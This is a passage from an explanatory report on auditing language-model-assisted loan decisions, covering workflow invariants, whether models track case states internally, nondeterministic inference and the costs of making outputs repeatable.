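An auditor can confirm this without tracing every path a file might take. According to the University of Washington notes, it is enough to show that the starting state is allowed and that no single step leads from an allowed state to a forbidden one. Only one step ends in "refused", and it requires a recorded reason and no open dispute. Both steps that end in "approved" also require no open dispute. Disputing a decided file sets the flag and moves the file out of its final stage in one operation. If the software did these separately, a refused file would briefly be contested, and the second invariant would fail.

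Removing a condition shows what the check can catch. If the software could approve a file without looking at the "contested" flag, an applicant could dispute a fact one day and get an automatic decision the next. If the officer could refuse without a recorded reason, the first invariant would still hold, because an uncontested file only gets to the officer after a proposal that records a reason. But the check of single steps would report a violation, because it also covers the unreachable combination of a file under review with no reason and no dispute. The engineer would then have to restore the condition or prove separately that this combination never occurs.

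All this concerns the design and doesn't show that the recorded reason is true. The lender still needs software that enforces the table, which a later section covers.

### Four candidates for the state

The loan machine uses the workflow state, but "state" might also refer to the system's weights, its activations or the text in its context.

A model's weights are finite, and anyone who has the weights file can read them. But they don't record whether a case arrived this morning or an officer has already refused it. They are better understood as part of the transition function than as a state space, because they help determine what comes next for a given input.

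Activations differ from case to case. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, counts 131,072 of them for each token in Llama-7b, a small model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each. If each number is stored in 16 bits, one token has more than 10^600,000 possible patterns. To make this manageable, *LUNA* compresses the lists of numbers, sorts similar ones into cells or clusters, and treats each group as a state. *ReGA* (2025) uses clusters in a similar way to recognise unsafe inputs. The result is a finite list of states, but the groups reflect statistical similarity and may not correspond to stages such as "refusal proposed". The next section takes up the empirical question of whether a model tracks anything like the stages of a case.

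Activations are also hard to compare across versions of a model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) could measure how far activations moved after an update for only three of their five main pairs of versions, because the measure requires both versions to have the same number of activations per layer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, has 3,584 per layer, while its successor in the study has 4,096.

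*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) supports treating the context as the state. It proves that a language model is equivalent to a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each possible context is a state. Adding a token leads to the next state, and once the context is full, the oldest token drops out. A toy model with two tokens and a context of up to three has 14 states, and the paper writes out the whole chain. Real models have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible contexts of 1,000 tokens.

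Most possible contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones by assuming that only a limited number of tokens can sensibly follow each token. If ten could follow each, there would still be about 10^1,004 meaningful contexts. An auditor can read any one of them, but the same facts in different words make a different state. Updating the model doesn't alter a stored text, but it changes what the model is likely to write next and may change how the software divides the text into tokens.

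| Candidate | Finite? | Readable? | Meaningful? | Unchanged between model versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | As numbers, with access to the file | Not one by one, and the same for every case | No |
| Activations | Yes, but enormous | As numbers, if someone recorded them | Only after interpretation | No |
| Text in the context | Yes, but enormous | Yes | Yes, though many texts mean the same | The text, yes; what follows from it, no |
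| Workflow state | Yes, 32 in the example | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes, unless the lender changes its software |

The workflow state is stable and verifiable partly because it omits so much of what is in each file. Two files at "facts extracted" may contain quite different payslips. They have the same permitted next steps, but a model reading them won't behave the same way. The workflow state therefore describes what the system may do with a file, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the model will write.

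### Why size alone is not the obstacle

Nobody could check 10^5,000 contexts one at a time, but a short proof can cover even infinitely many states. The University of Washington notes give an example in which a robot with infinitely many possible positions never enters a danger zone, a circle of radius 3 around the origin. The robot starts at the point (0, 5) on a grid, and each move takes it one square north or one square south-east. A move north increases the sum of its coordinates and a move south-east leaves the sum unchanged, so the sum never falls below 5. Every point in the circle has a sum below 5, so the robot can never reach it.

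Abstraction works on the same principle by grouping states that don't differ in any way that matters to the property. If the loan machine also stored income and debt as whole euros from 1 to 10,000, it would have 3.2 billion states instead of 32. Katoen calls such growth the state explosion problem. But the transition table uses the figures only to test whether the ratio is above 40%, so an engineer can sort the pairs into two groups and check 64 states.

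Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, used this technique to verify a processor circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states. They built the simplified model directly from the program that described the circuit, without constructing the full one. If a condition must hold on every path, as an invariant must, a proof in the simplified model is also valid for the original. A failure in the simplified model may be a false alarm, because grouping can create paths that the original doesn't have.

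Predicting how likely each outcome is requires a stricter grouping of states. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) requires all the states in a group to have the same probabilities of moving to each other group, a condition known as lumpability. According to the paper, this may hold only approximately in practice. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which derives states from the recorded steps of AI agents, therefore treats the resulting model as an estimate that needs statistical tests to show when the grouping fails.

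Contexts are harder to group than circuit states, and their number has little to do with it. An invariant is useful because some steps are impossible, but if software draws each token at random from the model's full list of probabilities, every token has some chance of coming next. A result in Zekri and colleagues' paper implies that any full context can then turn into any other, given enough steps. The model alone would therefore satisfy no invariant that forbids even one full context, however rare. Always taking the most likely token removes most of these paths, but someone would still have to work out from billions of weights which ones remain. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that software can also guarantee the format of an answer by blocking certain tokens. This could ensure that the income field contains a number, but not that the number is right.

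### Stability under repetition, changed inputs and updates

TS 8200 leaves the user to specify the range over which a system should be stable. Three ranges matter for the loan model, and it can be stable over one but not the others.

Repetition means running the same version on the same payslips again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores how consistent the outcomes are on one task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that extracted the right income in eight runs out of ten would score 0.36, and one that did so in five out of ten would score 0. The paper separately scores whether the system takes the same steps each time, because varying steps make a compliance audit harder even if the outcome is always the same.

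A system that always gives the same output for the same input may still react to a trivial change in that input, as the two versions of Li Wei's application suggested. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separates the effect of the applicant's profile from the effect of the prompt's wording by varying both in a loan-approval test. In two versions of Google's Gemma model, most of the explainable variation in decisions came from the profile. LLaMA-70B, a larger model from Meta, responded strongly to the profile but also visibly to the wording.

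Rabanser and colleagues measure the same thing by dividing accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. This ratio is less useful for an individual applicant, because a model could get a perfect score of 1 by judging 98 of 100 files correctly under both wordings, yet misread different people's payslips with each wording.

A correct system sometimes has to change its answer when the input changes slightly. The lender's rule, for example, refuses this applicant at an income of €3,224 and approves her at €3,225. A lender that claims its system is stable under small changes therefore has to list the changes that shouldn't affect the decision, such as changes in grammar or in the order of the documents.

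Updates are the third range. Sheng and Lu studied negative flips, their term for questions that an old version of a model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. Qwen3 was about four percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 on average in their tests, but it failed a school arithmetic problem that Qwen2.5 had solved. The problem asks for the weekly earnings of a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The right answer is $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is what the teacher would earn if she taught on only one weekday and Saturday. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because both versions always chose the most likely token. The models tested had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the rate of negative flips may differ in the models a lender would rent today.

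The way a lender words its instructions may matter too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models on judging search results. For nearly all model families, more correct judgements became wrong after an update when the prompt imposed a rigid series of steps than when it was simpler. The paper suggests, but didn't test, that this happens because a slight shift in the weights can change one step and so the whole assessment.

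A lender using a rented model may not know that the model has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can replace a hosted model without changing its address, and that they rarely disclose which behaviour got worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends keeping to one version where the provider allows it, and repeating the lender's own tests after every change.

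### Stable does not mean correct

Suppose the loan model reads only the first payslip in each file. It extracts €3,000 for this applicant every time, however her application is worded, and the next version has the same defect. The model is stable in all three ways, but its answer is wrong by €300. It still gets the full score of 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, because a system that fails in every run has p = 0, and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. They designed the measure this way to separate reliability from accuracy.

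The workflow wouldn't help either, because both invariants would hold. TS 8200 gives a similar example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted the risk. The system has failed to operate as specified, but under TS 8200's definitions that failure alone doesn't put it in an unsafe state.

An unstable model might be easier to catch, because the lender would see different answers on different runs and know to check the file. With the stable model, someone has to compare the extracted income with the payslips to find an error.

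## Whether a language model keeps track of the case inside itself

The lender's software records that a file is at "assessed" and that nobody contests it. A language model reading the same file may hold equivalent information in its activations, because predicting what comes next often depends on where the case stands. If it does, an auditor could in principle read the case's state from the model as well as from the log. Activations are hard to interpret directly, but researchers can test whether a model tracks states by looking only at which next steps it treats as possible.

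### Same state, same continuations

The test comes from a theorem John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. It concerns deterministic finite automata, which are finite state machines in which the current state and the input determine the next state. A file's history is everything that has happened to it so far. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the rules permit after a history s. In the smallest machine that enforces the rules, two histories s and t lead to the same state exactly when L(s) = L(t).

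Suppose two applicants each earn €3,300 and pay €1,290 a month towards debts. For the first, the model reads both payslips correctly and the software calculates a ratio of 39%. The second is the refused applicant, whose ratio is now also 39% because she disputed the income and the officer corrected it. Both files are now at "assessed", with no recorded reason for refusal and no open dispute. From here on, the rules allow the same actions on both. The software may approve the loan but not propose a refusal, and either applicant may still dispute a fact. The files are therefore in the same state, even though one has a much longer history.

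To pass the test, a model must treat these two files alike through every later sequence of steps. It must also distinguish them from a third file with the same figures but an open dispute, because an officer has to settle the dispute before any decision.

A model can fail by splitting one state into two. It might propose a refusal for the corrected file because the text still mentions the old refusal, and the applicant would then be worse off for having been wrongly refused. It can also fail by merging two states, for example by proposing approval whether or not a dispute is open, which breaks the lender's rule about contested facts.

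Checking only the next step can miss a merger. At "facts extracted", the software calculates the ratio next, whether or not the applicant contests anything. The difference appears one step later, when the software may decide the uncontested file but must refer the contested one to an officer. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

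An auditor would still need the log even if a model passed, because two histories can count as the same state even though the auditor needs to tell them apart. These two applicants are an example, since the lender initially refused only one of them.

### Taxi routes, board games and puzzles

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two measures of a model's implicit world model, meaning the states and rules its outputs imply. The compression score uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. It is 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories, and lower otherwise. The distinction scores use pairs that lead to different states, and compare the continuations allowed after one history but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the model reproduces. Because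 language models give almost every token some probability, a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the state consisted of the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some variation, and one from random walks.

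| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded from activations | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models did very well on the older tests, shown in the first two columns, but the two trained on shortest routes did badly on the new measures. The model trained on random walks could tell different states apart almost perfectly, yet for half the states it failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same one. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map included streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass above others. Occasional slips don't explain this, because adding errors to correct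 routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

The faults mattered once the routes included detours. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the shortest-route model were valid. This fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. When a dispute sends a loan file back to an earlier stage, that is a detour of this sort, and a model trained mostly on files that went straight through may have seen few of them.

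Results on the board game Othello were more encouraging. A model trained on computer-generated games did well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on tournament games did badly. The two had scored about the same on the older tests. So a transformer can learn the states of a game well, but whether it does depends on the training data.

The team also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression, which means it often judged the same continuation differently after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. The best compression score was 0.53, from the largest Qwen 1.5 model. All eight models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between solving a task and tracking its states is still a reason not to infer one from the other.

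### Extracting the machine from a small network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) had earlier gone further with smaller networks and written down the state machine itself. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, they worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as their state.

Their method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. The first checks whether a given sequence is acceptable, which can be done by running the network on it. The second checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network completely, which can't be done exactly in practice. The researchers therefore divided the network's possible states into a few regions, treated the regions as a second automaton, and compared it with the proposed one. Where the two disagreed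 on a sequence, the network's output showed which was wrong. If it was the proposed automaton, L* used the sequence as a counterexample to improve it; otherwise, the program split a region in two.

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for seven standard test languages, each needing at most five states. On random automata of varying sizes, it recovered the exact automaton in 36 of 54 experiments.

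The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. Extraction soon revealed that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states and still described the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

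An automaton like this would be close to ideal for an auditor, who could compare it with the lender's transition table row by row. But the networks were tiny by today's standards, the method slows down badly when behaviour is complicated, and agreement between the two automata doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. A transformer can also use its stored activations for every earlier token, instead of carrying forward a single list of numbers as its state.

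### What the architecture can track

Some limits come from the network's design and would remain even with perfect training. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use the example of five people who each hold a coin and keep trading. To say who has which coin at the end, a reader has to apply every trade in order. But a transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, however many trades there are.

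In complexity theory, TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve in this parallel way. The circuits may use gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. Tracking the coins is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the coins correctly for trades of every length.

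Merrill and colleagues proved the same limit for popular state-space models, an alternative to transformers. These models carry a running summary from token to token, but the summary does not let them track every kind of state. In experiments, neither transformers nor state-space models learned the task with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network learned it with one. A small change to the state-space design removed the limit.

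The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, but a loan file is short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that an idealised transformer with 32 layers can follow any finite automaton for inputs of up to 107 tokens, and one with 80 layers for up to about 440,000. This shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

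Writing down intermediate steps lets a transformer compute more. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a slightly generalised transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it can write extra tokens in proportion to the length of the input. A logarithmic number of extra tokens, roughly ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds little to what it can compute.

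For a loan file, the model could write the stage and both flags after each event. It would then only have to read the last state it wrote, s, and the next event, a, and write δ(s, a), which is one row of the transition table, rather than work out the whole history at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, describes the proofs in this area as working the same way, with the generated tokens used to track the state. Writing the state down makes tracking easier and also moves the state out of the activations and into text, where the lender's software can log it and compare it with the case record.

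### Where current models stand

The difficulty of tracking depends on how each update works. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels and tests models on each with a benchmark called StateBench.

| Level | Kind of update | Example in a loan file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that is set once | The date the application arrived |
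| 2 | A new value that replaces the old one | The stage of the file |
| 3 | A new value calculated from the old one | Whether the number of reminders sent is odd or even |
| 4 | Values that change places | Two account numbers that staff entered the wrong way round and swap |

StateBench contains sequences of 8 to 64,000 updates, written in six formats, including code and spreadsheet cells. The paper tested four recent commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the first two levels, but on the third and fourth their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

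The loan workflow needs only the second level, provided the text lists only the steps that took effect. The latest step normally gives the stage, and the latest dispute or settlement shows whether a fact is still contested. A dispute after a final decision also reopens the file, which adds one simple rule. Current models should be able to do this for a file with a dozen steps.

The task becomes harder if the text also lists attempts that the software ignored. For example, four attempts might occur in this order: the software calculates the ratio, the officer opens the file, the software proposes a refusal, and the officer settles the facts. Under the lender's table, this sequence moves an uncontested file from "facts extracted" to "refusal proposed", because the second and fourth attempts have no effect, and from "refusal proposed" to "facts extracted", because the first and third have no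 effect. If the sequence repeats, the model has to work out whether it has occurred an odd or an even number of times, which is a third-level problem. The lender can avoid this by leaving ignored attempts out of the context, or by having the scaffolding state the current stage and flags.

Format also matters, at least for smaller models. Some models with 275 million parameters scored almost perfectly on first-level problems in one format but near chance when the same problems referred to spreadsheet cells. So a lender that tests a model on tidy event logs can't assume the same result for bank statements and emails.

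The network's design also matters. The paper's small models were trained on sequences of at most 256 updates. Those built on Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, stayed accurate on the first three levels at 64,000 updates, while the transformers became unreliable on longer sequences.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) reports weaker results on updating a record. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to simulate a software environment and give its configuration after an action. With reasoning switched on, they were right in 99–100% of cases where the configuration should stay the same, but in only 19% to about 25% of cases where it should change. A test made up mostly of steps that change nothing could therefore greatly overstate how well a model keeps track. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and the task is harder than choosing one of eight stages.

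In *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, the independent researcher Kanagawa (2026) comes closer to asking a model to run the lender's workflow. Kanagawa asked six AI products to carry out a fuzzy-logic procedure without writing code. In fuzzy logic, a measurement can fit several labels to different degrees, so a room might be "warm" to degree 0.7 and "hot" to degree 0.3. The procedure, which Kanagawa first programmed in 1987 to adjust an industrial controller, looks up measurements in tables, goes through stages in a fixed order, and stops at the first sufficiently clear result.

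The products passed 15 of 24 runs, where a pass required every intermediate value and the answer to be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four of its cases, Gemini Flash failed all four, and the others each passed two or three. In one failure, ChatGPT found the correct row of a table, in which two labels had degree 0.9, but then used a third label with degree 0. In another, Copilot reached a valid result and the rules required it to stop, but it continued because the answer format seemed to require another figure. The second error would especially worry a lender, because a workflow depends on steps not happening when the rules forbid them.

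Kanagawa concludes that such failures are architectural and that more test cases would not change the verdict, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Each product had one main session, with only a partial repeat, and one product's perfect score is hard to reconcile with a general inability. That score is also weak evidence, since a model that got half of such cases right would pass four in a row one time in 16. The preprint examined only written output, so we can't tell from it whether the models lost track internally or held the right value and failed to use it.

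### From a decoded state to a decision that depends on it

Some evidence indicates that networks represent states internally. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a survey, cites Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves, as evidence that such representations can emerge without anyone building them in. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) discusses a 2021 experiment in which Li and colleagues gave a language model English descriptions of actions in a small, restricted world. They found evidence that its activations represented the state of that world after the actions. The 2025 paper calls this a local world model, because nothing showed that the representation would explain the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

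The Manhattan experiment offers similar evidence. Vafa and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations, to identify the current intersection. The probe was right at least 91% of the time for the trained models, compared with 10% for a network with random weights, so training had clearly put information about location into the activations. But the model with the 91% result had a compression score of 0.10, which shows that an accurate probe did not mean the model treated equivalent routes alike.

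A lender could train a probe to detect whether an applicant contests a fact, but it should check what the probe has learned before relying on it. If only 5% of files are contested, a probe that always answers "not contested" is right 95% of the time. A more accurate probe might still detect only the word "dispute". The lender could test for this by including files in which an officer has already settled the dispute, so that the word is present but the correct answer is "not contested".

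Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is available. The model might propose approval based on the debt ratio alone and ignore the dispute. Establishing that its proposal depends on the decoded state requires changing the activations directly. An engineer could take an uncontested file that the model proposes to approve, leave the text unchanged, and alter the activations to represent an open dispute. If the model then refers the file to an officer, the altered activations caused the referral. The reverse change on a contested file should remove the referral.

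The engineer would also need to make equally large changes in unrelated directions for comparison, because almost any change can alter the output if it is large enough. The income figure and the rest of the answer should stay the same, and the result should hold for files with different wording and histories. If the output doesn't change, the engineer can't conclude that the model doesn't use information about disputes, since the same information may be stored elsewhere in its activations. An auditor would need such results for the exact version of the model that processed the applicant's file, and evidence that they apply to files like hers.

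## Repeating a decision and proving which model made it

Before an auditor experiments on a model, she has to know that it is the one that produced the refusal. The lender could mistakenly give her a newer version or deliberately substitute a more compliant one.

The auditor could give the model the same payslips again and see whether it extracts €3,000, which is called re-execution. Neither result would show whether the lender used this model, because many models can read €3,000 off a payslip and the same model can give different answers on two runs. Re-execution is more useful for studying how the model behaves, since she can change the applicant's name and check whether the output changes.

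In record replay, software plays back the model's stored output, "€3,000", without running the model, and the auditor watches the rest of the system calculate 43% and propose a refusal. If the record is complete and genuine, this reconstructs the case exactly, but it provides no new information about the model.

Inference means running a trained model, and a proof of inference is evidence that a model with particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input. The proof identifies the model, but it would be just as valid if the lender had never given the model the second payslip.

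### Why the same payslips can give a different answer

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model's next token is chosen. At temperature zero, software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to a model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

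Part of the cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model computes a huge number of long sums, and the last digits of each depend on the order of the additions.

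This matters because the order can change. Most of the programs that do these sums on a graphics processor (GPU) give identical results when they run twice on identical data. But a server usually processes an applicant's payslips in a batch with other requests that arrive at about the same time, because a GPU works most efficiently on many at once, and the size of the batch determines how the programs divide each sum. When the batch is small, a program may split one long sum into parts, compute them side by side and then add the results, whereas it may add the same terms in one go when the batch is large. Other customers' requests can therefore change the rounding in this applicant's case. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason that the same prompt gets different answers.

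The differences are tiny and usually don't matter, because the most likely token is far enough ahead, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. If the model gives nearly equal scores to €3,000, the income on the first payslip, and €3,300, the total of both payslips, a change in the last digit of a score could decide whether the applicant gets her loan.

Once one token changes, the rest of the text tends to change too, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an eight-billion-parameter model one at a time, then again under a realistic load. The two answers to each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further matching runs of tokens.

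The order depends on more than batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also found effects from the number and version of the GPUs. These effects were worst in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the order also depends on how the server processes a text. If the server reads 100 tokens together and then produces 50 more one by one, it groups the sums differently than if it had read all 150 together.

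Xin and colleagues also measured how often this changes a final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of server load. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. A lender should therefore expect the model's written explanation to vary far more often than the income it extracts. Still, the smaller model's final answer changed on 2.5% of the problems, even though its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three load levels.

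### What it costs to make a model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the programs so that each adds its terms in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The model runs more slowly, because a fixed order prevents some of the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models on servers, have since adopted the same approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

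Xin and colleagues found a more efficient method. Many fast programs already add numbers in a fixed order once running, and the batch affects only which program the server picks and its settings. Their software finds the few values through which the batch influences these choices and holds them constant.

| Source | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | One job on vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
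| LMSYS, September 2025 | Three workloads on an eight-billion-parameter model | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which has to be repeatable | 56% fewer tokens per second for all 11 |
| Xin and colleagues, late 2026 | Models with 30 and 70 billion parameters | 4–17% more time per token, against 67% to about ten times as long with the built-in modes |

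The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but making output repeatable clearly slows models less than it used to. A lender might also be able to limit the slowdown to credit decisions. In Gond and colleagues' *LLM-42*, the server generates text the fast way, then recomputes it in a fixed order and discards any tokens that differ. It can skip the recomputation for other requests. Xin and colleagues report that their method was faster in live serving even when only 2% of requests had to be repeatable, though they compared it with their own adaptation of *LLM-42*.

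Switching on a repeatable mode doesn't guarantee repeatability. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that nobody had defined what the whole system has to guarantee. Under their definition, if the model and its set-up are the same, two requests with the same prompt and random seed must get exactly the same scores for every possible next token, at every position both runs reach. They tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang in four configurations. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every kind of test. In one of these tests, which changed only how the server divided a long prompt into chunks, vLLM matched in none of 90 comparisons. The definition is stricter than a lender needs, because a small difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged. But the results show that a lender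 has to test the exact model and settings it uses.

Qin and colleagues built a system and proved mathematically that it meets their definition, assuming that certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly. It passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs more slowly than either program in its normal mode.

All of this also works at temperatures above zero. Software can pick each token using "random" numbers that depend only on a starting value, the seed, and SGLang lets the user set a seed for each request. But the lender has to keep the seed, the weights, the serving software, its settings and the exact context. It also needs the same kind and number of GPUs, because the outputs in Xin and colleagues' system match only when the set-up is the same. Recreating all this could be difficult if a dispute reaches a court three years later. A lender that rents its model can't do it alone,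 and the provider may have retired the model by then.

### What happened when researchers repeated financial decisions

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, summarising information for clients, and writing database queries. They ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature zero, two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, gave the same output every time. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in two of 16 runs (12.5%). Khatchadourian and Franco recommend the small models for all regulated tasks and label the largest "non-compliant".

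The data don't support such a broad recommendation. By the paper's statistical method, 16 matches in 16 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%. The models also differ in design, and size can't be the whole explanation, since Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B, and Gond and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter model's output varied under load. Both authors work at IBM, which makes one of the two models that passed. The laws covered earlier require records, reasons and consistent performance, but not identical output on every run. The finding that the type of task matters is more useful. At a slightly higher temperature of 0.2, database queries stayed the same, while answers about company filings were consistent in only 25–75% of runs.

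Repeatability is easier to measure than accuracy, but more repeatable systems may not be more accurate. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) is a study of agents, here language models that call other software, such as a sanctions check, before they decide. Khatchadourian has revised his claim about this relationship more than once. In the January version, he reported a correlation of r = 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. In the March version, which covered 4,705 runs of seven models on three benchmarks, he attributed the January figure to reconstructed data and reported a correlation between determinism and accuracy of −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.31.

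The March data show no detectable correlation, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one in either direction. An interval that wide normally corresponds to only about 24 data points, presumably because the correlation compares averages over groups of runs. The October version drops the correlation, so a lender has no good evidence either way on whether a more repeatable model would be more accurate. It also drops a benchmark of portfolio tasks with inconsistent totals and labels, leaving a description of 2,957 runs. In one configuration, the agent reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

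A separate experiment with newer models found a similar gap between decisions and the steps behind them. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases. Half were suspicious transactions and half errors in financial data. The paper calls these runs replays, but they were re-executions because the models ran afresh each time.

| Share of runs that agreed with the most common result | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
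|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, with their inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and passed the problem to a human each time. On the first run, however, it searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while on the other two it found an entry that summarised 50 similar cases. Khatchadourian doesn't claim that the first run was worse, and some of the variation he counts is only in wording. For an auditor, though, a repeated decision to hand off a problem is weak evidence that the model looked at the same documents each time.

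### Keeping the decision step fixed

A lender could also accept some variation in how a language model reads documents and use a fixed program for the decision. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, tested the fixed-program part of this design on student advising. A small neural network receives 12 numbers about a student and some information about her progress over time. It scores five actions, such as arranging a call with a tutor or doing nothing, and always picks the one with the highest score. In tests on 800 students, it never gave two different actions for the same input.

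Taking the highest score doesn't by itself guarantee the same decision each time, because rounding varies with the order of additions and can change which score is highest. But the network has only 624,000 parameters and can run on one ordinary processor core, so that order is easy to fix. The network chose the same action as the benchmark in 93.6% of cases. However, the benchmark was a rule that Atkinson, who works for the company Verificate, wrote, and the network was trained on examples of it, so the figure is weak evidence that the advice was good.

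The study also took its 12 numbers from a clean database, so it didn't test how reliably a language model could extract them from documents. Extraction is the main risk in the loan case, because even with a fixed decision network, the language model could still read the same payslips differently on two runs.

### Replaying the record

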